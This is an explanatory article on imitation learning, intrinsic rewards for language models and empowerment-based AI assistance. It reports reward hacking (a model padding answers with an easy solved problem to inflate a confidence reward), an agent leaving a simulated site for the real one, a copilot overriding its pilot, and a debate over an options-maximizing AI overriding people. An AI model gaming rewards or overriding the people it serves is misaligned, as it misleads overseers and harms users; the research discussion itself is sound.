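The horizon doesn't appear in this formula. The number of demonstrations limits the chance that the agent departs from the expert at least once in an attempt, and a departure can reduce the total reward by at most R. Longer attempts give the agent more chances to go wrong, but longer demonstrations also contain more examples of the same policy.

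The grid robot has five actions in a 25-cell room and receives a reward of 1 at the door. About 3,600 demonstrations guarantee, with 99% confidence, that its score is within 0.1 of the expert's. A room this small needs far fewer in practice, but the guarantee requires the same number whether an attempt lasts ten steps or a thousand.

If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, R equals the horizon, and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon. The loss again grows with the square of the horizon if the policy has a separate rule for each step, because each demonstration then gives only one example of each rule. This can also happen if the expert acts partly at random. In tests by Foster and colleagues on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer attempts did not make copying worse.

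Imitation is harder for robots, because a policy can exactly match a choice among five moves but will nearly always get a joint angle slightly wrong. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems where small disturbances die out on their own. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this growth, as can diffusion policies, which generate actions with the kind of network used to make images. Both reduced the error in a simulation of an especially difficult system, although doing nothing eventually worked better there than any learned policy. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help.

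These results assume that the agent can't practise. An agent that tracks recorded motions in a simulator experiences the consequences of its mistakes and is rewarded for returning to the recorded motion.

Practice in SONIC's largest run took about 630 billion environment steps, with 128 GPUs each simulating 4,096 robots for 24 steps in each of 50,000 rounds. A physical robot taking 50 actions a second would need 400 years to take that many steps. Averaged over the clips, though, this is about two million steps per motion, only about twice the million that the simulated infant needed to learn a single roll.

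### Tracking compared with dense and sparse rewards

A fixed recording of a person lifting a cup is of little use if the robot's cup stands somewhere else. Singh, Abbeel and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion*, therefore trained a network on 1,000 recordings of people handling objects. From the recent positions of the fingertips and the objects, the network predicts where a person's fingertips would go next. A simulated robot hand then learns with the reward

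r = −‖k̂ − k‖² + λ × r_task

where k̂ is the predicted position of the fingertips, k is their actual position after the robot has moved, and r_task is a fairly sparse reward for the task. All methods in the study also had a small penalty for energy use.

For lifting an object, the sparse reward begins only when the hand has raised the object off the table and is moving it towards the goal, around step 130 of a successful attempt. The expert-written dense reward, which came with the benchmark, also guides the hand to the object and adds bonuses for lifting it and for success. Agents trained on the sparse reward alone failed to learn. With tracking added, the results were close to those of the dense reward:

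| Task | Tracking plus sparse reward, compared with the dense reward |
|---|---|
| Lift an object | Similar final success, slightly slower learning |
| Lift one object among several | Similar final success, faster learning |
| Lift an object and drop it into a bin | High success, but slightly lower |
| Open a drawer | Similar performance |

The agent probably learned faster among several objects because the network already predicted movements towards the right one, while the agent with the dense reward had to learn to tell the objects apart. All the tasks used the same network and the same λ. On the lifting task, the method also worked with three different robot hands, with 12 to 20 joints, after small changes to the learning settings.

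This is good evidence that human recordings can replace much of a dense reward, though it comes from three runs per method, all in simulation. The baseline could also have been stronger, since Eureka's model-written rewards have beaten many expert-written ones. The choice of imitation method matters too. Two older methods that used the same human data failed with the sparse reward, and succeeded only 19% and 38% of the time even with a dense one.

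This kind of tracking reward also takes considerable computation. The network has six layers of 512 units each, so one prediction takes tens of millions of operations if the layers have the usual structure, compared with about 15 million for the ant's empowerment estimate. The network's predictions drifted when the robot's movements no longer resembled the human recordings, a form of compounding error that Singh and colleagues reduced by adding random noise to the network's inputs during training.

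### What do the data and computation cost?

In an early large project, *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid paying for most of their demonstrations by training a Minecraft agent on online videos. These videos don't record the players' keypresses and mouse movements, so the team paid people to play while a program logged both. They used 1,962 hours of this data to train an inverse model, which infers the player's actions from video. The model identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly and labelled about 70,000 hours of online video.

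The players earned $20 an hour, and the project spent about $160,000 on them. Recording all 70,000 hours at that wage would have cost $1.4 million. Baker and colleagues later estimated that 100 hours of labelled play, costing $2,000, would have been enough for most of their results. Training the copying policy took about nine days on 720 GPUs. The policy learned to chop down trees and sometimes built a crafting table, but it made only 0.19 tables per hour, while the paid players made 5.44.

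Motion tracking also required a lot of computation at first. SONIC used about 21,000 GPU-hours. *QTOP* (2026) reports that another tracker, Humanoid-GPT, used 15,000 GPU-hours, three quarters of them to train 384 policies that its developers then combined into one.

The compute needed for imitation learning fell sharply in late 2026. *SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) first trained a network to predict the simulator's physics, then used it to improve the policy directly. After three hours on one GPU, the policy scored higher than a leading tracker that had trained for seven days on 128 GPUs. It failed on 25 of 129,514 test motions, compared with 179 for the other tracker.

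| Project | Recordings | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Video PreTraining, 2022 | 70,000 hours of video | About 156,000 |
| SONIC, 2025 | 611 hours of motion capture | About 21,000 |
| SuperMimic, October 2026 | Up to 264 hours of motion | 3 to beat the earlier tracker, about 20 for no failures |
| *HoloMotion-1.5* (2026), November | Over 10,000 hours of motion | 83 |

The GPUs and tasks differ, so the table shows only the general trend. Computation is no longer the main obstacle to tracking human motion. A large part of SONIC's motion capture, 288 hours from 522 actors, is public, so other teams can reuse it instead of hiring actors for the same movements.

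Tasks that involve objects still need their own demonstrations. To teach the SONIC robot to put an apple on a plate, people wearing virtual-reality headsets steered it through the task 300 times. A second network learned from these recordings to give commands to the tracker, and the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. Throwing a soda can into a pedal bin took 1,000 demonstrations, and the robot succeeded in 6 of 10 trials. If each demonstration lasted a minute, 300 of them would take five hours, plus setup time. That is a lot of human time for one task when a language model can write and test rewards without a person present, although policies trained on those rewards still have to work outside the simulator.

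### The design work that remains

SONIC's reward has seven tracking terms and five penalties, each with its own weight, although the paper's abstract describes motion tracking as a way to learn from people without manual reward engineering. Matching the head, wrists and ankles counts four times as much as matching the position of the pelvis. Each joint beyond its limit subtracts 10 points, and other penalties discourage shaking and jerky foot movements. Each tracking term also has a tolerance, such as the 0.1 metres in the formula above. The reward is at least as complicated as the model-written one for plugging in a charger, but it saves work because designers tuned it once for hundreds of thousands of motions.

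Using the same recordings for a new purpose can require new reward weights. In *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics*, Leonardis, Thanawalla and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse arm to track recordings of a mouse reaching for water, and they also wanted its muscles to behave like real ones. With a reward for matching joint angles alone, the arm followed the movement to within a millimetre on average, but its biceps was much more active than the mouse's. Many patterns of muscle activity can produce the same movement, so the recording didn't determine how much effort the arm should use.

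The team therefore added two penalties:

r = 5 × match − 0.15 × control − 0.01 × energy

The control term is the sum of the squared muscle commands, and the energy term multiplies the speed of each joint by the force on it. The team chose the control weight by trying seven values, with five training runs each. The arm learned the movement within 40 million steps. The simulator can run that many in about half a minute on two GPUs, so the search needed little computation, but judging the results required electrodes in a live mouse's muscles.

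It isn't clear that the search achieved its aim. Leonardis and colleagues report in their results that the control penalty improved the match for the biceps and made little difference for the triceps, but they write in their discussion that a higher penalty increased the error. The energy penalty had no noticeable benefit. All the data came from 46 reaches by one mouse.

Human recordings also have to fit the robot's body. A humanoid robot has different proportions and fewer joints than a person, so a program has to find robot poses that correspond to the human ones, which is called retargeting. Luo and colleagues then discarded motions such as climbing stairs and sitting down, which their robot couldn't reproduce in an empty simulated space. They started with about 700 hours of recordings and trained on 611. A robot with different proportions would need its own retargeting and probably new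 training.

Singh and colleagues avoided retargeting by matching fingertips to fingertips, a rule they defined once for each hand. This works only for hands that resemble human ones, whereas empowerment doesn't require a robot to resemble a human. A gripper with two flat jaws has no obvious counterpart to a ring finger, and a six-legged robot has few parts that correspond to a human's.

### Beyond the demonstrations

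An agent doesn't always need a demonstration of the exact task. Singh and colleagues used recordings that didn't show anyone dropping an object into a bin. The predictions still helped the robot grasp and lift the object, and it learned the rest from the task reward. SONIC can also follow new motions that another network generates from a written command or a piece of music. In both cases, the new behaviour combines or varies movements that people have recorded.

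Imitation learning makes it harder for an agent to surpass the demonstrator. Behaviour cloning aims to match the expert, so the guarantees from Foster and colleagues only bound how far the agent can fall short of the expert. Motion tracking has a similar limit, because a robot that tracks a recording of a slow runner loses reward if it runs ahead.

Video PreTraining got past this limit by using imitation as a first stage, much as other projects use pretraining on an intrinsic reward. Baker and colleagues gave the agent ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. An agent that started from scratch earned almost no reward. Collecting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, so an agent choosing at random between attacking and not attacking would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

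Starting from the copied policy, the agent learned to find diamonds in almost 20% of attempts, compared with 15% for human players. It made the pickaxe in 2.5% of attempts, compared with 12% for human players. This second stage took about 14 billion frames of play. It also needed a penalty for deviating too far from the copied policy, because otherwise the agent forgot skills before it had a chance to use them.

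Baker and colleagues designed the reward for this stage by hand. They listed the items on the way to the pickaxe and gave each a value, with lower values for items the agent had to collect in bulk and higher values for those near the end.

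## Do intrinsic rewards work for training language models?

Developers train language models in the same two stages as the Minecraft agent in Video PreTraining. The model first learns to imitate human-written text. Reinforcement learning then improves its policy, which is its rule for choosing the next token (a word or part of a word). The reward is usually sparse. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that only the final answer to a reasoning problem typically earns a reward, so the model gets no credit for good intermediate steps.

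### What do the usual rewards cost?

One common reward comes from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. For mathematics and programming, developers can instead use a program that compares the language model's final answer with a reference answer or runs its code on a set of tests.

These checks take little computation. The expensive part is the material they need:

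| Reward | Reusable for new tasks | New work |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | The training method | Comparisons for new kinds of answers |
| Answer checker | The comparison program | A reference answer for every problem |
| Code tests | The software that runs the code | Tests for every problem |
| Proof checker | The checker | A formal statement of every theorem |

At ten minutes per answer, an expert would need more than 2,800 hours to write and check reference answers for 17,000 problems. Ding (2026) adds in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that reference answers become harder to obtain as models approach expert ability.

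### Confidence, entropy and agreement

Intrinsic rewards for language models replace the reference answer with a number computed from the model's own output. At each step, the model gives a probability p to every token in its vocabulary. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure of confidence called self-certainty. For a vocabulary of V tokens, its value at one step is

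−(1/V) Σ log₂ (V × p)

and the reward is the average over the whole answer. With four possible tokens and probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, self-certainty is 0.62 bits. With four equal probabilities, it is 0.

An entropy reward is the negative entropy of the same probabilities, which is −1.36 bits in the first case and −2 bits in the second. A third reward measures agreement among several of the model's answers to the same question. Each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise.

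These rewards add almost no computation to training. A model with three billion weights needs about six billion operations to produce one token, and computing self-certainty over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens adds about half a million. Voting only requires comparing the final answers, because the usual training algorithms already sample several answers to each question.

In robots and games, the main obstacle was often the amount of computation needed to calculate the reward. For language models, it is that a confident error can receive full reward. Unlike curiosity and empowerment, which depend on how the world responds to the agent's actions, confidence and agreement depend only on what the model produces. No outside event lowers the reward for a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

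### When is the majority right?

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, and the model writes eight solutions. The last column counts how many of the eight rewards are the same as an answer checker would give:

| Final answers | Majority answer | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 10, 14, 14 | 12 | 8 of 8 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 12, 12, 14 | 10 | 1 of 8 |
| 10, 10, 12, 7, 9, 14, 15, 20 | 10 | 5 of 8 |

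In the first row, voting works as well as an answer checker. In the second, it rewards five wrong solutions and neither of the two correct ones. The voted answer in the third row is also wrong, but five wrong solutions still correctly get a reward of 0 because they don't match it. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this a "lucky hit" in *TTRL*.

The training algorithm GRPO, which most of these studies use, then computes an advantage for each solution:

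advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In the first two rows, the majority solutions get an advantage of 0.77 and the others get −1.29. Training therefore makes the answer 12 more likely in the first row and 10 in the second. If all eight solutions agreed, every advantage would be zero, and the problem would no longer affect training.

Taking more votes doesn't correct a wrong majority, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a question has only two possible answers. If each solution is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among five solutions is right 68% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right about 98% of the time. If each solution is right 40% of the time, those figures fall to 32% and about 2%.

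Repeated training also makes the initial majority answer more likely. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of the training objective with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. If each round of training fully optimized this objective, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. With a factor of 2, odds of 5 to 3 would become 10 to 3, then 20 to 3, and after ten rounds the majority answer would have a probability of 99.9%. Real training changes the odds more slowly, but in the same direction as long as the majority answer stays the same.

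### The first results

Zhao and colleagues trained small models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with 128 problems per update and seven solutions to each. The table shows the results for a model with three billion weights, Qwen2.5-3B:

| Reward | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
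| Reference answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Agreement | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Training with self-certainty as the reward gave slightly worse results in mathematics than training with reference answers, but better results on both programming tests, even though the training problems contained no code. The model often learned to explain its reasoning before writing a program.

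Some of the improvement probably came from learning to give a usable answer at all. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, improved from 0.2% to 71.1% on school mathematics, but before training it had mostly responded to chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense.

The confidence reward also led to reward hacking in one test, when Zhao and colleagues scored answers with a fixed copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model learned to add an easy, already solved problem to its answers, which raised the confidence score while accuracy collapsed. Computing confidence with the current model prevented this in their experiments.

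Zuo and colleagues trained models on the test questions themselves, without the reference answers. The model wrote 64 solutions to each question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. A mathematics model with seven billion weights improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

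The AIME result shows how much lucky hits can matter. At the start of training, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct because the wrong answers were scattered. This advantage has limits, and a smaller model trained separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500 gained 45 percentage points on the easiest level but only 17 on the hardest.

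### How can wrong votes improve a model?

On MATH-500, the trained model's average accuracy was higher than the 66.4% the original model reached with a majority vote over 64 solutions. Training therefore did more than teach the model to give its original majority answers.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by noting that each update adds up the changes suggested by a whole batch of problems and applies the total to the same weights. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If the errors from 256 wrong votes point in unrelated directions, their sum is only about 16 times the size of one error, while 256 changes that share a direction add up to 256 times the size of one. Useful changes can therefore outweigh the errors.

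An experiment tested this by deliberately reversing some correct rewards. Reversing 30% of them at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged, but reversing about the same share based on answer length pushed the model slightly away from the right direction. Wrong votes therefore do the most damage when they share a cause, such as a widespread misconception.

Training with reference answers still produced a better model than training with voting rewards. After 20 updates, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 solutions on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting rewards and to 84.5% with reference answers. Single-solution accuracy rose by 23.7 percentage points with voting rewards and a similar 26.2 with reference answers. Voting mainly taught the model to give good answers more consistently, while reference answers also corrected more of the cases where the model's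 majority answer was wrong.

### Do the gains last?

Longer training on many problems tends to reverse the gains. He et al. compared five intrinsic rewards by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 math problems. Training with the voting reward at first matched or exceeded training with reference answers, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings, performance collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

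The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers too short, since every extra token lowers the total. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance deteriorated more slowly with voting and self-certainty rewards.

In runs of 600 updates, training remained stable with up to 128 training problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. A model trained on 32 problems improved on other tests even when nearly all its majority answers to those 32 were wrong. These results make intrinsic rewards more promising for adapting a model to a small set of questions than for large-scale training.

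Ding offers an explanation for the effect of size. Some weights affect a single problem, while others push all answers in the same direction, for example towards a favourite number. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of training, but the shared weights still receive a signal from all of them. The model can end up giving the same answer to everything. In Ding's simulations, this happened above roughly

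N = 2.6 / (λ²G)

problems, where λ measures how strongly the shared weights affect each answer, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. If every problem has two possible answers and the model initially gives its preferred one a probability of 62%, G is 0.51 with three votes per problem. The limit is then about 500 problems for λ = 0.1 and about 125 for λ = 0.2. The formula is less reliable for real networks. When Ding applied the theory to a small language-model-style network, it ranked the runs by risk but underestimated how often they collapsed.

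Training with external rewards can also collapse. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained models on programming problems with an external grader, and their success rates rose and then fell, sometimes to nearly zero. Developers can notice this and stop training because the reward falls along with performance, whereas a reward based on voting can approach its maximum while accuracy collapses.

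### How much depends on what the model already learned?

A model's earlier training seems to matter more than the choice of intrinsic reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares Llama models with Qwen models, some of which had extra training in mathematics. The Qwen models learned useful skills from imperfect or self-generated rewards in mathematics and science, but not on graph puzzles, which are rare in training text. The Llama models had trouble in all three areas. One Llama model did much better after further training on mathematical text and worked examples of reasoning.

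Llama models don't always fail, however. In experiments by Zuo and colleagues, an eight-billion-parameter version improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 with voting alone.

He and colleagues used the collapse to test a model's potential. They trained seven models with voting rewards and settings that sped up the collapse, and the models collapsed after 14 to 195 updates. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with reference answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. They say the test needs no reference answers, but they define collapse by comparing the voting rewards with correct ones, so it seems to need at least some answers.

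Most of these experiments used models with at most eight billion weights. It is unclear whether the much larger models that companies now train would collapse as soon, since their most common answer to a question is more often correct at the start of training.

Several methods try to prevent the collapse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) suggests stopping early or controlling the order of the problems, although choosing when to stop is easier with some reference answers. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) greatly reduced collapse by supplying correct answers for selected problems. These approaches bring back some of the labelling cost.

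He et al. favour checks that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as running code or verifying a formal proof. They also tested a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target and then judges its own solution. Checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding the combination, and using the model's judgement as the reward worked much better than an entropy reward. A model that already followed instructions well improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Open-ended tasks such as giving advice rarely have such an easy check.

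### Curiosity bonuses for reasoning

Some researchers combine an answer checker with the opposite kind of intrinsic reward, which favors answers to which the model assigns low probability. In *CDE* (2025), this bonus, B, is the negative average log-probability of the tokens in an answer. One of the entropy rewards that He and colleagues tested is the same quantity with the sign reversed.

The bonus in *CDE* can't exceed a fixed fraction of the ordinary reward r:

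total reward = r + min(αB, |r|/κ)

where α scales the bonus and κ sets the limit. Suppose r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, α is 1 and κ is 4. A correct answer whose tokens typically have a probability of 0.8 earns 1.22, and one whose tokens have a probability of 0.5 earns 1.25. A wrong answer earns 0 however surprising it is. The limit prevents the model from earning reward for strange but useless text.

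*Count Counts* (2025) uses a novelty bonus based on estimated visit counts. The bonus excludes text that is new but irrelevant, such as Python code in a mathematics task where the model can't run programs. Without this filter, the model could earn rewards for irrelevant text, much as a robot rewarded for novelty can earn them by watching static on a television.

An exploration bonus can help in a different way from a confidence reward. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) used entropy to encourage longer and deeper reasoning, and its models solved more problems at least once when given many attempts. A checker can reward these rare successes, whereas a majority vote would usually count them as errors.

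### Measuring the empowerment of language model agents

Language model agents browse websites and use software, so their actions affect things outside the model. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used empowerment to measure how much control such agents have, not to train them, in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. Their measure, a form of effective empowerment, is the average mutual information between an agent's next action and a later state, given the current state.

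Their method, EELMA, starts with transcripts of the agent at work. A language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. Two further networks, φ and ψ, then learn to pick out the observation that really came later from a set of others. They do this once with the current observation o alone and once with the action a as well. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores:

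E = average of [ φ(o,a)·ψ(o⁺) − φ(o)·ψ(o⁺) ]

where o⁺ is the later observation. If knowing the action makes the later observation much easier to identify, the action probably influenced it.

In two small text games where the researchers could also calculate empowerment directly, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct values. When the researchers didn't ask the agent to reason before acting, its empowerment in a grid world fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits.

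The link between empowerment and task success was less consistent. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the four areas. The fourth, online shopping, showed no clear relation. Agents there had to reason about prices as well as find the right page. Across all WebArena results, the correlation was only 0.39. This was still higher than for simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, but the comparison covered only four models.

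An agent can also have a lot of influence without being useful. One model often left a simulated Reddit for the real website, which raised its empowerment but didn't help with its tasks. In a customer-service test about retail orders, smaller models had higher empowerment than larger ones because their many different invalid requests produced many different error messages. All the models completed only 3% to 7% of those tasks. In the airline version, where they succeeded more often, empowerment and reward ranked the three models in the same order.

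Empowerment may be more useful for finding important moments in an agent's behaviour. Song and colleagues hid login details on a website and let agents look for them. Entering valid details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (The estimate approximates mutual information and can be negative, although true mutual information can't.) A monitor could use jumps in estimated empowerment to detect when an agent gains access to something, without needing a list of every kind of access.

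The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. A correct username gives no access without the right password, so the effect of typing it depends on the next action. An estimate based on single actions can miss this kind of control, as it did with the two switches and the lamp.

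## Can an AI assistant aim to widen people's options instead of learning their goals?

An AI assistant can also use empowerment as its reward by measuring the options of the person it helps instead of its own. Suppose a person stands in the north-east corner of the five-by-five room, and the assistant can open the door there. Opening it raises the person's two-step empowerment from 2.58 to 3 bits, as it did for the robot. The assistant therefore opens the door, without knowing whether the person wants to leave.

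The usual alternative is to infer a reward from the person's behaviour. That can go wrong if the person makes mistakes, changes their mind or doesn't act as the assistant's model assumes. In *AvE* (2020), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues instead added empowerment, a measure of the person's options, to the assistant's reward. They believed this was the first successful use of empowerment with real people. The method did not outperform an assistant that knew the person's goal.

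### Cannell's argument

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, made a much broader claim. He argued that even an AI far more capable than people wouldn't need a detailed model of human values, because empowering people would be almost enough. His argument rests on three premises:

- Nearly all long-term goals benefit from the same means, such as knowledge, health, wealth and influence. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence.
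- A powerful AI could pursue these means for itself by maximizing an approximation of its own empowerment.
- Such an AI would have learned models of itself and of other people.

If all three hold, Cannell says, a selfish AI and an altruistic one differ mainly in whose empowerment they maximize. The designers would have to identify the people to empower, but not describe what those people value.

Cannell also considers this safer than learning values. Predictions of what people will want are less reliable further into the future, and an AI that acted on a wrong prediction could do lasting damage. Health and knowledge are likely to be useful whatever people come to want. He makes an exception for short-term pleasures such as an expensive meal, which the AI would have to learn about directly.

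Instrumental convergence also creates a problem for the proposal, because a selfish AI and an altruistic AI would both begin by gathering knowledge and resources, and people couldn't tell them apart by watching them. Cannell suggests inspecting the AI's internal workings and testing it in closed simulations.

### Keeping options and using them

People often give up options to get something they want. In one test in *AvE*, a copilot program helped people land a simulated spacecraft. The copilot made landing easier when empowerment had a suitable weight, but when the weight was too high, it tended to override the pilot and hover. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a family with a new child, who have fewer choices of holiday, though nobody wants an assistant to stop people from having children.

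Cannell replies that hovering keeps options open only over a short horizon. If fuel were limited and the pilot had years of life ahead, landing would preserve more options. This reply works for the spacecraft example but not for the family one, since having a child may narrow the parents' options for decades.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that an AI that always aims for people to have options later will always have a reason to stop them from using their money or influence now. Cannell's answer is to set a date. For example, the AI could maximize people's empowerment as of 2048 and disregard what they did with it in 2049. Byrnes accepts that this solves that specific problem. However, somebody has to choose the date, and until then the AI would still have a reason to discourage people from using their options.

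Some options are also harmful to have. A person who asks their bank to block gambling payments gives up an option on purpose, and an assistant that removed the block would raise their empowerment.

### Do human values reduce to options?

Cannell thinks that curiosity, the desire for status and even fun evolved mostly as approximations of empowerment. He treats sex and reproduction as the main exception, along with the love and altruism connected to them. To account for altruism, he suggests empowering humanity as a whole, though he says this may require a rule for combining different people's interests.

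Byrnes agrees that many human drives increase people's options, but he doesn't agree that people want things in order to have more options. Fear of heights preserves a person's options by preventing falls, but an infant can't work that out. People also want friendship for its own sake. Byrnes imagines a system of automated contracts that coordinates people better than trust does. An AI that maximized options might install it and remove people's feelings of trust and friendship. He would count this as a loss even if everyone ended up with more options.

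An AI could also empower a person by making them want power more. Cannell replies that a superhuman AI could gain more by producing wealth for the person directly. He adds that the AI must preserve the person's identity, because otherwise it would be empowering somebody else. But this requires defining which changes leave someone the same person, and a good definition would have to cover much of what people value. Byrnes has the stronger case here, because Cannell's remedies rely on judgements that the proposal was meant to avoid.

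Byrnes also doubts that training would give an AI exactly the intended objective. He would judge the proposal by the goal a particular training method is likely to produce, rather than by the merits of perfect empowerment. He adds that an AI that cared about human flourishing would often widen people's options anyway, as a means to that end.

### Why is another person's empowerment harder to compute?

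Cannell expects that an AI would need about as much compute to calculate one person's empowerment as to calculate its own. That may be true if the AI already has an accurate model of the person, but building that model takes a large part of the total compute.

An assistant knows its own actions but has to observe or infer the person's. The person's options also depend on what the assistant does, so their empowerment can change when the assistant's policy changes. In the five-by-five room, a person and an assistant can occupy 625 combinations of cells instead of 25. To compare all its ten-step plans by listing every ten-step sequence the person could follow under each, the assistant would have to consider 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations.

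A person's control also depends on what they perceive and know. In the earlier example of a lamp with two buttons, a person who doesn't know the wiring has 0 bits of control over the lamp. If an assistant knows the wiring and wrongly assumes that the person does too, it would credit them with 1 bit. It would then get no reward for explaining which button does what. To avoid this mistake, the assistant needs a model of what the person sees and believes.

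### Variety of reachable states

Du and colleagues replaced channel capacity with the variety of states a person could reach. According to Myers and colleagues, the method simulates random actions and measures the variance of the final states.

The variance of the positions reached by random actions is much easier to compute than empowerment, but the two can rank situations differently. Suppose a person can reliably reach either end of a line, at positions 0 and 10, but nowhere in between. If random actions lead to each end equally often, the variance is 25 and the empowerment is 1 bit. If the person can reliably reach every whole-number position from 0 to 10, and random actions lead to each equally often, the variance falls to 10 while the empowerment rises to 3.46 bits.

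Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, rewarded an assistant for the number of states another agent could reach. In a grid world, the assistant opened a door for the other agent. With a long enough horizon, it also moved aside to let the agent through a tunnel to a reward that the assistant had no information about. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the tunnel because the agent would have had fewer options inside.

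### Learning which actions make a difference

Myers and colleagues developed a method for larger environments, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). The assistant's reward has almost the same form as the estimate that Song and colleagues later used for language model agents, but it measures the influence of the person's actions:

r = [ φ(s,a_R,a_H) − φ′(s,a_R) ] · ψ(s⁺)

Here s is the current state, s⁺ is a later one, a_R and a_H are the actions of the assistant and the person, and φ, φ′ and ψ are trained networks. The reward is high when knowing the person's action makes the later state easier to identify.

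ESR doesn't have to list action sequences. It measures influence under the person's current behaviour, which leaves out many irrelevant possibilities but also means that an option the person never tries adds nothing to the reward.

Myers and colleagues also proved a link to the person's own reward. For a long enough horizon,

average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(total empowerment)

where β measures how strongly the person favours better actions. The proof assumes that the person could eventually reach every state and that their possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The result therefore says little about people whose goals concern only a few features of the world.

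The main test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The "person" was a network that had learned to copy human play. The table shows the average game scores with four different assistants:

| Kitchen | ESR | Inferred reward | AvE | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
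| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR scored 21% to 40% higher than an assistant that acted at random. In Coordination Ring, it learned to wait for the other cook to put an onion in a pot and then add one itself. These results are good evidence that ESR scales better than AvE, but weaker evidence that empowering people works better than learning their goals, because the one reward-inference method tested did no better than random actions in two of the kitchens. The table also doesn't include an assistant trained on the game's own score, so it doesn't show how much help was possible.

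### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. Such assistants often start well and then make a choice that the programmer has to undo. The paper's method, Empower, trains a model to write the predictable part and stop before the next real decision.

The method cuts an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of each token after the cut. It keeps the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above 2^(−η), where η is a setting. With η at 0.32, the limit is 0.80. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.3, the running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.24, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

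Predictability limits empowerment because the mutual information between a person's next token and the later text can't exceed the token's entropy. A person therefore has little influence when writing predictable text, so the assistant can write it for them. But entropy is only an upper limit on influence. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does.

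The method needs no human feedback or reinforcement learning, so it takes far less compute than estimating empowerment directly. Ellis and colleagues trained models on a language model's attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. In tests with a simulated programmer, one small model trained this way had more than twice the success rate of the strongest alternative.

They then asked 18 people to program with Empower and with the same underlying model limited to suggestions of 20 tokens:

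| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

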